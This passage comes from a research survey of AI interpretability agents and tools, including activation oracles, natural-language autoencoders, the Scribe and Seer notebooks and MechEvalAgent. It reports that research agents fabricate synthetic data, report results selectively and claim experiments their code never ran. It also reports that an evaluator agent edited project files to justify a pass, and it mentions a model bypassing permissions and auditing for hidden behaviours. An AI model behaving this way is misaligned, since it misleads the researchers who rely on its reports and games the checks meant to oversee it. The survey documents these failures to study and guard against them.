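or 13 points, so a single threshold at 30 would have mislabelled many borderline edits. The false claims are not obviously false, because the agent had considered each of them worth testing.

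The researchers started with 4,433 claims about Gemma. They removed those with a vague mechanism, those whose effect did not reappear when an agent repeated the edit, and those whose edit changed several things at once. This left 1,294 claims, 682 true and 612 false. A second set contained 1,497 claims about Qwen3-8B.

In the tool test, a predictor agent reads the conversation and one claim, then gives the probability that the claim is true. Some predictors can also make up to five calls to one tool:

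| Tool | The agent chooses | The tool returns |
|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | a segment of the conversation and a question | an answer in words |
| Natural-language autoencoder (NLA) | up to 32 token positions | a description of the activation at each position |
| SAE | up to 32 token positions | labels of the 15 strongest features at each position |

All three tools only read activations. The researchers excluded steering and patching because using either would come close to running the experiment that decides the answer.

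### How the tools turn activations into text

#### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained a copy of the target model to accept activations alongside ordinary text. The oracle's prompt contains a layer number, a row of placeholder tokens and a question. After the oracle's second layer, the program takes one recorded activation $v_i$ for each placeholder, rescales it to the length of the vector $h_i$ already there, and adds it:

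$$h_i' = h_i + \|h_i\|\,\frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|}$$

The later layers then process the result like any other part of the prompt. The training data contained about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a system prompt, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests to predict the tokens just before or after those whose activations were recorded. The trained oracle accepts any question. It named the secret word 21% of the time when tested on models that hint at such a word but never say it, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

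An oracle can answer correctly without revealing anything new if it works out from the activations which words the target was reading and answers from those words. This is *text inversion*, and *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls it the usual objection to methods that describe activations in words. To test for it, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues taught target models facts about invented people, then gave them only a person's name. The oracles for open models named attributes such as a favourite food about 14% of the time, up from about 5% without training. The oracles therefore extracted a little information that was not in the text.

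Oracles also guess when the evidence is weak, because nobody trained them to express doubt. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found that simple rewordings of a question shifted their own oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction. They also warned that a question can suggest a plausible but false answer.

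#### Natural-language autoencoders

An NLA avoids leading questions because the agent cannot ask it anything. It consists of two language models. The *verbaliser* receives one activation $h$ and writes a description $z$. The *reconstructor* sees only the description and tries to recover the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on summaries written by Claude, then used reinforcement learning to reduce the error $\|h - \hat{h}\|^2$, where $\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction. They report quality as the fraction of variance explained:

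$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar{h}\|^2}$$

Always guessing the average activation $\bar{h}$ scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Their NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The descriptions often contain invented details. For a passage about Korean history, the NLA named a historical record that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than specific details, and that claims repeated at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Even an accurate description may only summarise the conversation. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that a summary would be enough to pass tests in which a description must identify the conversation it came from.

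#### Sparse autoencoders

The SAE tool uses existing feature labels from Neuronpedia. Five calls can return up to 2,400 labels, and any of them may be too broad or wrong, as in Parkhamchuk and Payne's study.

### No tool improved the predictions

The table gives AUROC scores for how well three predictor models separated true from false claims among the 1,294 about Gemma.

| Predictor has | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
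|---|---|---|---|
| conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues also varied the number of calls and token positions with Opus 4.8. The difference from the conversation-only predictor ranged from −0.012 to +0.004, and every 95% confidence interval included zero. The tools also did not help on the Qwen3-8B claims or the full set of 4,433 Gemma claims. Gemini did significantly worse with the NLA and the SAE.

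The tools did influence the predictors' answers. The NLA changed Opus 4.8's yes-or-no answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, and more than 80% of these changes were to "no effect". Accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. We calculate that overall accuracy fell by about two points.

In an earlier run, for example, Gemma recommended MiniLM, which cannot generate text, for building a chatbot. The proposed edit added that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The NLA's descriptions contained no sign that Gemma represented MiniLM's limitation, so the predictor correctly lowered its probability from 0.50 to 0.25 that the edit would matter.

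The same reasoning failed on a tabloid headline about a television star who "gave the crew more than expected". Gemma turned the headline into a story about secret charity, but stopped doing so when "crew" was replaced with "fans". The NLA's description at "crew" mentioned only a 1960s television programme. The predictor inferred from this lack of evidence that the word was unimportant and lowered its probability from 0.34 to 0.20.

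In a third case, the NLA's descriptions suggested the wrong cause. Gemma filled in the channel name "xqc" in a request about the streaming site Twitch. It had copied the name from an unrelated tool's default setting. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would have no effect.

### Training on the same experiments

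The experiments also provide training data. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims about its own behaviour and Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. Each model was given one of its conversations and a claim, and learned to answer yes or no. On claims from new investigations, both models improved substantially and came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8 reading the same conversations.

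The researchers then tested the models on planted hints, which the training data had not targeted. In one test, a user asks who was at fault in a personal dispute and adds their own opinion. In the other, an exam question from the MMLU benchmark comes with a cue such as a professor's supposed answer. The model must say whether its answer would change without the hint. We calculated the accuracies below from the published error rates. Guessing would give 50%.

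| Target and hint | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 50% | 86.5% | 77.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, exam cue | 50% | 65% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 50% | 55.5% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam cue | 59% | 72% | 79.5% |

Training helped in all four cases, but only one trained model outperformed Opus. The larger model still answered "no" too often, which lowered its accuracy more than its AUROC.

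When the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on claims about Qwen3-8B, it predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and Qwen likewise predicted Llama's behaviour as well as Llama did. These gains therefore don't show that the models had learned to inspect their own activations. Training models to write full explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they were specific, confident and often wrong.

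*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) did find an advantage for a model that shares the target's weights. The study added an "observer" role to Qwen3.6-27B and trained it to answer questions about the assistant, partly with CHIVE's method. On tests such as detecting lies and flattery, the observer's average AUROC was 0.907, compared with 0.684 and 0.647 for two larger outside models trained on the same data. But a different outside model without this training scored 0.828 by reading only the transcripts, so the two trained outside models may have scored low partly because of how they responded to the training.

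### Why reading activations did not help

The conversation may already contain most of what the tools reveal. The researchers tested this for the NLA on 952 of the Gemma claims. A judge model found at least one supporting clue in the NLA's output for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, so the clues carried some information about which claims were true. But adding them to the conversation-only prediction raised the AUROC by 0.001.

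The researchers also re-examined four cases in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used an NLA to suggest why a model behaved as it did. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian because of badly translated training data. In every case, two older Claude models given only a description of the behaviour named the right cause within three guesses at least 60% of the time. Researchers who already knew the causes wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier.

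Redundancy may also explain why similar tools did better on implanted behaviours. If a model has a secret word, the word stands out in its activations because it appears nowhere in the conversation. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) recovered the secret word for most such models by applying an NLA to the difference between the trained model's activations and the original's. In the CHIVE cases, the cause of the behaviour is usually a visible part of the prompt, and the predictor has to work out which part matters.

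Poor use of the tools is a less likely explanation. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues rewrote the instructions by hand and had Claude Fable 5 optimise prompts and settings overnight. On short conversations, they also gave the predictor the NLA's output for every token, so it could not choose the wrong positions. None of these changes helped. The result differs from AuditBench's tool-to-agent gap because the NLA hardly ever surfaced the causal link. Its output stated that the edited feature caused the behaviour for only 3 of 479 true claims (0.6%), and reading every token raised the share only to 1.2%.

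It is harder to tell whether the tools are too weak. The researchers trained additional activation oracles for Qwen3-8B, but these did no better. The relationship between cause and behaviour could be present in the activations in a form that current tools miss, or visible only in the weights or in a trace of the computation. The experiments cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

They also do not test whether intervention would succeed where reading failed. Reading the conversation alone gave an AUROC of about 0.81, so reading is clearly enough for many claims. Nobody knows how much higher a perfect reader could score, because some effects may be unpredictable without running the edit.

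This matters for Anthropic's safety reports on new models, which use such tools to support statements like "the model viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". In a blog post about CHIVE, Karvonen and colleagues say this statement is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the permissions had it not viewed doing so as legitimate, which is a causal claim. They recommend treating such claims as suggestive until an intervention confirms them. They also note that most CHIVE behaviours are simpler than those in safety reports, and that more sophisticated behaviours might have clearer internal representations.

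An NLA can itself supply an intervention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a description suggesting that Claude Opus 4.6 planned to end a rhyme with "rabbit" and changed the rabbit references to mouse ones. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model with the difference between the outputs. This made the model switch to rhymes such as "mouse" or "house", but it worked only about half the time. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) describes a method for learning a change to the activations that reproduces the effect of a prompt edit, but training requires the model's responses to the edited prompt. The NLA method needs no edited prompt, so an agent could use it to test a suspected belief that no simple change of wording would isolate.

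## Notebooks and code in place of fixed functions: Scribe and Seer

Scribe, from the interpretability company Goodfire, and Seer, an open-source library that builds on Scribe, can give an agent a running Python session in which it writes each experiment itself. The predictor agents in the CHIVE experiments could not program their own analyses.

### Scribe: a session that stays open

A Jupyter notebook is a document made of cells, each containing code and its output. A program called a kernel runs the cells and keeps their variables in memory. The documentation for Goodfire's *Scribe* describes an MCP server that sits between the agent and the kernel. The agent still makes tool calls, but the argument is code that the agent has written. The server runs the code, returns the output and saves both in the notebook. Scribe works with general coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini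 CLI.

The output can be text, an error message or an image. An agent that accepts images can look at a plot it has drawn, or check whether an intervention changed an image model's output.

Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* (2025) calls access to a notebook the biggest lesson from the company's own use of research agents. Most coding agents run a script from start to finish, so every run imports the packages and loads the target model again. If loading takes four minutes and the agent needs ten attempts to fix errors in the code that follows, it spends 40 minutes on loading. In a notebook it would spend only four, because the model stays in memory and the agent reruns just the faulty cell.

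Scripts also leave a confusing record. Goodfire found that agents avoided editing existing files and instead created near-copies with names like `run_analysis_new.py`. Scribe keeps the code, figures and notes of one experiment in a single dated notebook with a descriptive name. The notebook can still mislead a reader if the agent changes a cell and reruns only that one, because later results may then depend on variables that the saved code no longer produces. Rerunning the whole notebook in a fresh session would reveal the problem.

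### Goodfire's examples

The four experiments Goodfire describes show what an agent can do with a notebook, but the company selected them itself and does not report how often the agent succeeds.

In the first, the agent investigated Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences. Goodfire gave the agent sample code for loading the model, an SAE and the genome of the bacterium *E. coli*, then asked it to find interesting features related to known biological concepts. One of the several features it returned, feature 2812, activates on regions that contain ribosomal RNA, which forms part of the cell's machinery for making proteins. Researchers from Goodfire and the Arc Institute had found the same feature and included it in the Evo 2 preprint.

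The match with the preprint is good evidence that the feature is real, but weaker evidence that the agent discovered it independently, because the agent's underlying model may have been trained on text about the feature. Haklay and colleagues found that Claude could reproduce most of a well-known circuit from memory, and Goodfire reports no similar check.

The other three experiments were on different kinds of model:

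- The agent took the difference between the activations of Flux, an image generator, on smiling and frowning faces. It then added this difference while Flux generated new images, which is the same steering method that researchers use on language models.
- In GPT-2, the agent looked for the sets of neurons that let the model recite the digits of pi, to learn how redundantly the model stores them.
- In a vision transformer, the agent identified a direction (an eigenvector) that could be used to prune weights and reduce unwanted memorisation.

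With fixed functions, a developer would have needed a new set of tools for each model. Goodfire also released a collection of interpretability tasks from published papers, including circuit discovery and probe analysis. The company says it has not rigorously audited the tasks and does not treat them as a formal benchmark.

### Seer: full or scoped access

Arya Jakkli is Seer's primary author, according to a funding request on Manifund. Seer rents a remote machine with a graphics processor, loads the target model and connects an agent to it. A typical experiment takes 10 to 60 minutes at $1 to $2 an hour, not counting the cost of the agent.

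The researcher chooses between two modes. In a `Sandbox`, the agent has a notebook on the remote machine and can run any code there. In a `ScopedSandbox`, the agent works elsewhere and can reach the target model only through functions the researcher has marked with `@expose`. The sketch below follows Seer's format. The logit-lens function is invented, and `load_target` and `logit_lens` stand for ordinary code the researcher would supply.

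```python
# interface.py runs on the remote machine
model, tokenizer = load_target()

@expose
def top_tokens(prompt: str, layer: int) -> list:
    """Return the ten tokens that this layer favours."""
    return logit_lens(model, tokenizer, prompt, layer, k=10)
```

```python
# Full access: the agent can run any code beside the model
sandbox = Sandbox(config).start()
session = create_notebook_session(sandbox, workspace)

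# Scoped access: the agent can call top_tokens and nothing else
scoped = ScopedSandbox(config)
scoped.start()
tools = scoped.serve("interface.py", expose_as="library",  # or "mcp"
                     name="model_tools")
```

The second-to-last argument determines how the agent calls the function. With `"mcp"`, `top_tokens` appears in the agent's list of tools, and each result goes into its context. To find the first layer of a 40-layer model where "Rome" appears, the agent may need 40 calls. With `"library"`, the agent imports the function into its Python code, where a short loop can query all 40 layers and print only the answer.

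Library access lies between fixed calls and an unrestricted notebook, much like MAIA's functions. The exposed functions must return simple data such as numbers, lists and text, so the agent never accesses the model directly.

#### Why scoped access allows a controlled comparison

To test whether an SAE helps an agent find hidden behaviours, a researcher can run the same agent on the same targets with and without an SAE function. In a full notebook, the agent without the function could download a published SAE or write its own logit lens, so the two groups might use similar methods. In scoped mode, the researcher controls all of the agent's access to the target, so a difference in success is easier to attribute to the function. Seer's overview suggests scoped mode for researchers who want to measure how well agents apply a new technique.

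AuditBench takes the same approach with its 13 configurations. Such a comparison tests one implementation of a technique, with a particular layer, filter and output format, so a poor result might come from those choices rather than the technique.

Seer can also save the state of a sandbox and restore it later, so that every run starts from the same point. In Seer's *Hidden Preference Investigation* tutorial, which uses full access, the researcher also hides the target's name. The target is a version of Gemma-2-9B trained to assume that its user is female. Its public name would reveal this, so the agent sees only "model_0".

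According to the tutorial, the agent typically notices gendered replies, compares activations on male and female prompts, and steers the model with the difference. It then concludes that the model has a hidden gender preference. The tutorial gives no success rate. Ordinary conversation already reveals the pattern, so the white-box steps mainly confirm a hypothesis the agent could have formed without them.

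### What free code adds

Seer's other examples include experiments that would be awkward to package in advance as fixed functions. In one, the agent compares Gemini 2.0 Flash with Gemini 2.5 Flash. It has no access to their activations, so it collects their answers through an API and runs the text through Llama 3.1 8B with an SAE of about 65,000 features. It then looks for features that are more active on one model's answers than the other's. Because these features describe Llama's representation of the answers, they can show that one model's answers are, say, more cautious, but not how either Gemini model computed them.

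Another example repeats an Anthropic experiment on introspection, using Gemma 3 27B. For each concept, such as lightning or oceans, the agent subtracts the average activation on a set of baseline words from the activation on the concept. It adds the resulting direction to the activations about 70% of the way through the model's layers, then asks the model whether it detects an injected thought and what the thought is about. The agent also asks without the injection to measure how often the model reports one when nothing was injected. With code, the agent can loop over every concept and both conditions, then calculate the detection rates in the same program.

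Goodfire also runs several agents on the same question in parallel. They often choose different methods, and the company treats agreement between them as a form of replication. This is weaker than replication by separate research groups, because agents built on the same model may make the same mistakes.

Code execution also needs its own security limits, since an agent may use it to get around restrictions on its other tools.

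### Bugs, invented data and selective reporting

A software agent can run a set of tests to find out whether its program works. Research has no equivalent test of whether a conclusion is correct, or whether a failed experiment deserves another attempt. Goodfire reports that its agents tend to resolve such doubts optimistically, in three ways:

- They invent data. When a bug or a blocked download prevents an agent from finishing, it may generate synthetic data and draw the figure it expected to see.
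- They report selectively. An agent may emphasise the one input out of 100 that worked, or describe an F1 score of 0.5 as meaningful. F1 combines precision and recall into a score from 0 to 1. On a yes-or-no task with equal numbers of each answer, always answering yes gives 0.67.
- They mistake bugs for discoveries. An accuracy of 100% should make a researcher suspect that the answers have leaked into the inputs, but an agent may accept it as a breakthrough.

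These observations come from one company's work and don't include rates. Goodfire uses critic agents to catch such errors, either by reviewing a finished experiment or by interrupting a running one. In one example, GPT-5 found an error in experiment code written by Claude Sonnet 4.

Fixed functions prevent some of these errors. An agent can't miscalculate an activation if a tested function returns it, but it can still draw the wrong conclusion from the number. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) asked ten agents to find the SAE feature that best represents a given concept among about 131,000 candidates. All the agents used one probing function, which accepts up to 64 texts and returns either the strongest features or the activations of features that the agent names.

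In three searches for features, the function gave the agents the evidence they needed, but they misread it in two. When Claude Opus 5 searched for a Portuguese feature, it wrote the same sentence in Portuguese, Spanish and English, then submitted a feature that scored 3.81 on the Portuguese version and 4.50 on the English one. For clinical symptoms, GLM-5.2 chose a feature that scored 70.25 on a medical history without any symptoms, and dismissed this result as negligible. For the concept "cat", Opus 5 found a candidate that scored 32.92 on sentences about cats but 44.00 on "Copycat killer", and correctly rejected it as a detector of the letters "cat".

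Such errors are harder for a reviewer to find in free-form code. When an agent with fixed tools claims to have ablated a head, the reviewer can look for the ablation call in the transcript. In a notebook, the reviewer has to work out whether the code ablates anything, whether it does so in the right place, and whether the reported number comes from that cell.

### MechEvalAgent: checking research by running it

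In the 2025 talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago gives examples of research agents' reports that their code contradicts. Some agents claimed to have run ablation studies that their code did not contain. Others described a check as causal validation when it involved no intervention. In one circuit study, the supposed validation only tested whether a component was already on the agent's input list.

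Tan's group built MechEvalAgent to find such problems automatically. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, tested it on 30 interpretability projects. A research agent working in Scribe produced 20 of them, ten on published results such as the IOI circuit and ten on open questions such as how a model represents sarcasm. The other ten were the code repositories of human researchers. MechEvalAgent, which also runs its code through Scribe, works through a checklist with three parts:

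1. *Coherence.* The evaluator compares the plan, code, results and conclusions. It also checks whether the effects are large enough to matter and whether the report gives any measure of uncertainty.
2. *Reproducibility.* The evaluator runs the code and looks for errors in its logic. A fresh agent then repeats the experiment without seeing the original report, so it can't copy the conclusions. Another agent checks whether the new numbers fall within 5% of the old ones.
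3. *Generalisability.* The evaluator tests whether the finding holds for another model and for new data, and whether any new method works on a similar task.

#### What it found

More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check. The scoring rule raises these figures, because MechEvalAgent evaluated each project three times and a project passed a check only if it passed in all three runs. Some failures are minor, such as repeated code or an error that the research agent may have fixed in the next cell.

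The individual checks are more informative. None of the 20 agent-written projects gave adequate error bars, confidence intervals or statistical tests for its main results, while six of the ten human projects did. Seven of the 30 projects did not carry out every step of their plans, which is the closest available measure of the problem in Tan's talk. The seven included a human project, a published repository on erasing concepts from models that lacked the code for its reported probes and adversarial attacks.

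Conclusions that contradicted the recorded results were much rarer. The published averages imply that only one project in 30 failed that check. It was probably the agent's study of the IOI circuit, the first example in this table:

| Project | What the report claimed | What the evaluators found |
|---|---|---|
| IOI circuit | the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis | the circuit alone kept −4.2% of the full model's logit difference |
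| Acronym circuit | a correlation of 0.66 | the agent had used only the first 20 examples without saying so, and the full dataset gave 0.72 |
| Unanswerable questions | the circuit is important | removing it had 0.73 times the effect of removing random components |
| Multilingual instructions | a neuron has an average support value of 0.13 | the value came from the translation task alone |

A circuit that explained the IOI behaviour would keep close to 100% of the logit difference. A negative share means the circuit on its own slightly favoured the wrong name. Bai and colleagues suggest the agent may have remembered the published conclusion and written that instead. The acronym agent's mistake made its result look worse, so the undisclosed shortcut wasn't an attempt to improve the score.

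Overall pass rates were similar, at 78.9% for human projects, 75.0% for agents' replications and 75.7% for agents' open-ended studies. Poor reproducibility is therefore not specific to agents. The groups are hard to compare directly, though, because the human repositories were larger and Bai and colleagues did not check them for instruction-following.

#### How far to trust the evaluator

Human experts applied the same checklist and found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of those and 51 others. Its verdicts agreed with the experts' more than 80% of the time. When Bai and colleagues prevented it from running code, or let it read only the report, agreement fell to about 45% on average. An automated reviewer therefore needs to run the experiments. Running them took MechEvalAgent under 30 minutes for most agent-written projects, while a human review took an average of 2.2 hours across all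 the projects.

Not all of the 51 extra failures are serious mistakes that people missed. MechEvalAgent had three chances to flag each problem, while each project had only one human reviewer. MechEvalAgent and the reviewers also disagreed about what counts as redundant code. Their verdicts matched on only 30% to 40% of projects, so such code may account for many of the extra failures. Study authors did the human reviews and also rated MechEvalAgent's explanations, scoring them above 4.7 out of 5.

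Reading the code corrected some human judgements. One reviewer criticised an agent for switching to GPT-2 Medium without a reason, but the program switched only when the first model failed to load. However, only a human noticed that the multilingual study had reported one task's result as an average.

MechEvalAgent also shares some faults with the agents it evaluates. In early runs it sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, or played down negative evidence when the instructions were unclear. Bai and colleagues now restrict its access to files and monitor changes, but it still occasionally alters code it is supposed to run unchanged.

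### Comparing notebooks with fixed tools

No published experiment appears to compare fixed tools with a free notebook for the same agent on the same interpretability task. The arguments for notebooks rest on experience reports such as Goodfire's, and the arguments against them are no better tested. Parkhamchuk and Payne chose fixed tools partly because they expected code to be slower and more expensive.

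The closest controlled evidence comes from software engineering and shows the opposite effect on cost. *The Devil Is in the Interface* (2026) compared coding agents given similar capabilities through different interfaces. Agents that wrote Python performed about as well as those with explicit tools, but took 41.6% fewer steps and spent 56.3% less on tokens. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) cites similar reports from Anthropic and Cloudflare, where models used code to call outside services.

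The savings may carry over to interpretability, because both kinds of agent can replace many separate calls with a loop. Equal accuracy is a less safe assumption, because a faulty program often fails a test or crashes, while a patching experiment at the wrong token returns a plausible number.

Within interpretability, Khan and colleagues came closest to testing an agent's interface when they compared Claude Code with their agent HYVE. But both agents wrote Python, so the comparison tested HYVE's prescribed stages instead.

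Seer already has the settings needed to run the missing experiment. A researcher could offer the same functions as MCP tools, as a library and inside a full notebook, then run one agent in each condition on targets with known answers. Comparing the first two conditions would isolate the effect of composing calls in code, and the third would also let the agent write new operations. The researcher would need to count false findings as well as correct ones, because an agent that invents data can finish quickly and cheaply.

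## Whether tasks defined for human analysts suit agents

Whether an agent calls fixed functions or writes its own code, it mostly performs operations that researchers developed for their own use. An attention map is a picture for a person to look at, and a list of top-activating examples is for a person to read in search of a pattern. An agent has different strengths and weaknesses, so it might do better with different tasks, or with the same tasks in another form.

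### Where the verbs come from

Researchers who study charts and maps have long classified what people do with them, because a chart or map is hard to judge without knowing its purpose. They usually base these classifications, called *task typologies*, on human practice, which they study through interviews, surveys or observation. For example, *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (Rehse, Grohs and colleagues, 2025) draws on 33 case studies in which analysts compared how an organisation's processes ran with how they were supposed to run. It sorts the 102 tasks extracted from those studies by six properties, including the analyst's goal and the kind of data.

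*A Multi-Level Typology of Abstract Visualization Tasks* (Brehmer and Munzner, 2013) draws on thirty earlier classifications and divides searching into four tasks, according to what the person knows at the start. The last column adds equivalents from interpretability.

| Task | Known at the start | On a chart or map | Inside a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| lookup | the target and its place | check California's election result, knowing where California is | read one feature's activation at a given token |
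| locate | the target only | find California without knowing where it is | find the layer where "Rome" becomes the logit lens's top token |
| browse | the place only | search one branch of a tree diagram for items with few siblings | list the strongest features at a given token |
| explore | neither | look for outliers in a scatterplot | find out whether a model has a hidden behaviour |

Interpretability researchers often use "locate" for browsing as well, but locating and browsing need different tools. A browsing tool returns what is at a given place, whereas locating requires a tool that finds the places where a given target occurs. AuditBench's SAE tool supports only browsing, so an agent that suspects a bias towards Russia cannot use it to find where features about Russia become active.

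Brehmer and Munzner also separate why a person performs a task from how they do it, two things that many earlier classifications mixed together. An analyst may compute a new variable for its own sake or to test a hypothesis. Many interpretability tools are named after methods, such as `run_patching` and `logit_lens`, so the agent has to work out which questions each one can help answer. Parkhamchuk and Payne's most useful tool, `verify_hypothesis`, is named after its purpose, but one example can't show that the name made a difference.

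Locate and compare, two of the five task primitives, have direct precedents in this literature. A reader who has found Texas and California on the map can compare their results, much as a researcher compares activations on two sets of prompts. The precedents for trace and attribute are looser. The earlier terms that Brehmer and Munzner collected include following a path through a graph and formulating cause and effect. But a path in a chart is already in the data, whereas the circuit-tracer library has to compute the edges before anyone can follow them. Direct logit attribution is also a calculation, rather than a conclusion a person draws after looking at a chart.

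Intervene has no counterpart in the typology and comes from causal experiments on networks. Manipulating a chart does not change what it represents, so hiding Texas on the map leaves California's result the same. Ablating an attention head, however, may change the computation in every later component that reads its output. The objection that interpretability tasks reflect human perception therefore applies mainly to locating and comparing, since a patching score is the same number whether a person or an agent reads it.

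### Reasons to keep human tasks

Language models are trained on many papers that use patching and the logit lens, so a tool based on these methods needs little explanation. An agent would have to learn a newly invented operation from its description alone. Training on a wide range of subjects also helps an agent interpret results. Goodfire gives an example in which the DNA model Evo 2 behaves differently on the sequences TAA, TAG and TGA. A machine-learning specialist might see nothing special in them, but an agent will recognise them as the three stop codons, which mark the end of a protein's instructions.

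However, reading about a method doesn't give a model practice in using it. Goodfire points out that there is far more training data for building software than for running research experiments. Familiarity also has a drawback, because a model that knows the methods may remember the published findings too, as Claude did with the IOI circuit.

People also have to check what agents find, and Goodfire considers this the main bottleneck in running more experiments. A researcher who knows activation patching can quickly see whether an agent chose a sensible pair of prompts. If the agent used an unfamiliar operation, the researcher would first have to establish that it measures anything useful. This is a strong reason for agents to present evidence in standard terms, but a weaker reason to limit every intermediate step to standard operations. A tool can return compact text to the agent and save a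 plot of the same data for the researcher.

Based on experience rather than a comparison of tools, Goodfire advises, "Don't get too hung up on building 'for agents.'" The company accepts that agents need some special infrastructure, such as Scribe, but it expects capable agents to need mostly what new colleagues need, including understandable software and good documentation.

The advice works well where one improvement helps both human analysts and agents. For example, the documentation for Haklay and colleagues' patching function apparently gives the wrong position for a token, which could mislead a student as easily as an agent. The advice is less useful where their needs conflict, such as over how much output a tool should return.

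### Sight, memory and patience

The opposing argument is that human sight, memory and patience shaped these tasks, and that agents differ in all three.

Researchers can spot patterns in plots more easily than agents can find them in printed numbers, but developers can reduce this difference. For a prompt of 20 tokens, each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads has 210 weights between tokens, or about 30,000 in total. A researcher can scan 144 small heat maps and spot the stripe that marks a previous-token head. Printed as numbers, the same maps would fill much of an agent's context, and the stripe would be hard to notice. Some agents, including Goodfire's, can now read plots. A developer can also compute how much attention each head pays to the previous token and return the five highest scores, so that the agent can find a previous-token head from a ranked list.

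Unlike a person's memory, an agent's context holds an exact copy of earlier results. But a long context makes those results harder to use, so Parkhamchuk and Payne gave their agent a tool for storing insights. Between runs, an agent keeps only what someone has saved for it, and Goodfire calls this lack of long-term memory a crucial limitation. The agent also never sees the chat threads and conversations that contain much of what a research team knows, such as which ideas have already failed.

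The claim about patience needs the most qualification, because although a program can repeat an experiment hundreds of times, an agent doesn't always do so when it would help. In AuditBench, the agent did much better with scaffolded tools that generated many inputs for it than with tools it had to call repeatedly. Developers can therefore get the repetition more reliably by building it into the tool.

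### SWE-agent: a new interface for the same model

In software engineering, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) ran an early controlled test of how much the interface matters. In *SWE-agent*, they gave GPT-4 Turbo 300 bug reports from real Python projects. The model fixed 11.0% of the bugs with an ordinary Linux command line and 18.0% with an interface designed for language models.

Yang and colleagues reasoned that people can ignore irrelevant text on a screen, while every token costs a language model computation and may distract it. Their interface shows 100 lines of a file at a time. The search command lists up to 50 matches, and if there are more, it returns none and suggests a narrower query. The editor rejects changes that introduce syntax errors. Older outputs shrink to one line each. The researchers then changed one part at a time:

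| Change to the interface | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| none | 18.0% |
| search shows matches one by one | 12.0% |
| no special search commands | 15.7% |
| viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% |
| viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| older outputs stay in full | 15.0% |
| editor accepts syntax errors | 15.0% |
| no special edit command | 10.3% |

The one-by-one search was modeled on editors for people, such as VSCode. A person can stop after a few matches, but the agent tended to go through every match until it ran out of budget or context.

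With 300 bugs, we estimate a standard error of about three percentage points for the difference between two rows, treating the runs as independent samples. The drop from 18.0% to 12.0% is therefore fairly convincing, but the finding that one-by-one search was worse than no search commands is not, because that difference is only 3.7 points.

The finding about search probably carries over to interpretability. A tool that returned top-activating passages one at a time could lead an agent to read hundreds of them, when a sample from each range of activation strengths would be more informative. The advice on error checking is harder to apply, because patching the wrong token doesn't raise an error. The tool could still return the token it patched along with the score, so that an agent that meant to patch "Italy" would see that it had patched "city".

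A special interface may also become less useful as models improve. *mini swe agent*, a later project by SWE-agent developers, gives the model only a command line. According to its documentation, much of SWE-agent's interface became unnecessary within a year, and the new agent solves more than 74% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. This figure isn't comparable with the 18.0% above because both the tasks and the models differ. SWE-bench uses the same minimal setup to compare language models.

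*From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026), a position paper, also treats interfaces like SWE-agent's as transitional, but argues for redesigning the underlying software so that machines can call it directly, instead of adapting agents to software made for people. The command-line agent's success shows that agents can get good results in software engineering without such a redesign, though it might still improve them. Interpretability agents may need special interfaces for longer, if their training data contains fewer examples of patching experiments than of command-line work.

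### Agentic-imodels: text for an agent to read

Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, redesigned the models that an agent has to understand. They worked on regression, which predicts a number from columns of data. Software can print a simple regression model as an equation:

$$y = 2.98x_0 + 1.97x_1 + 0.03x_2 + 0.01$$

Singh and colleagues measured how readable such text is by giving GPT-4o only the text and asking it questions about how the described model behaves. For example, GPT-4o might have to give the model's prediction when $x_0$ is 2 and the other inputs are 0, where the correct answer is 5.97. Other questions are about which input matters most, or what value of $x_0$ would produce a given prediction. The readability score is the share of correct answers. The researchers used 43 of the 200 tests to guide the development of new methods and the other 157 to check those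 methods afterwards.

A coding agent, either Claude Code or Codex, then repeated a loop:

1. It rewrote the code that fits and prints the regression model.
2. It ran the 43 readability tests and measured the accuracy of predictions on 65 datasets.
3. It recorded the idea and the scores, then tried another change.

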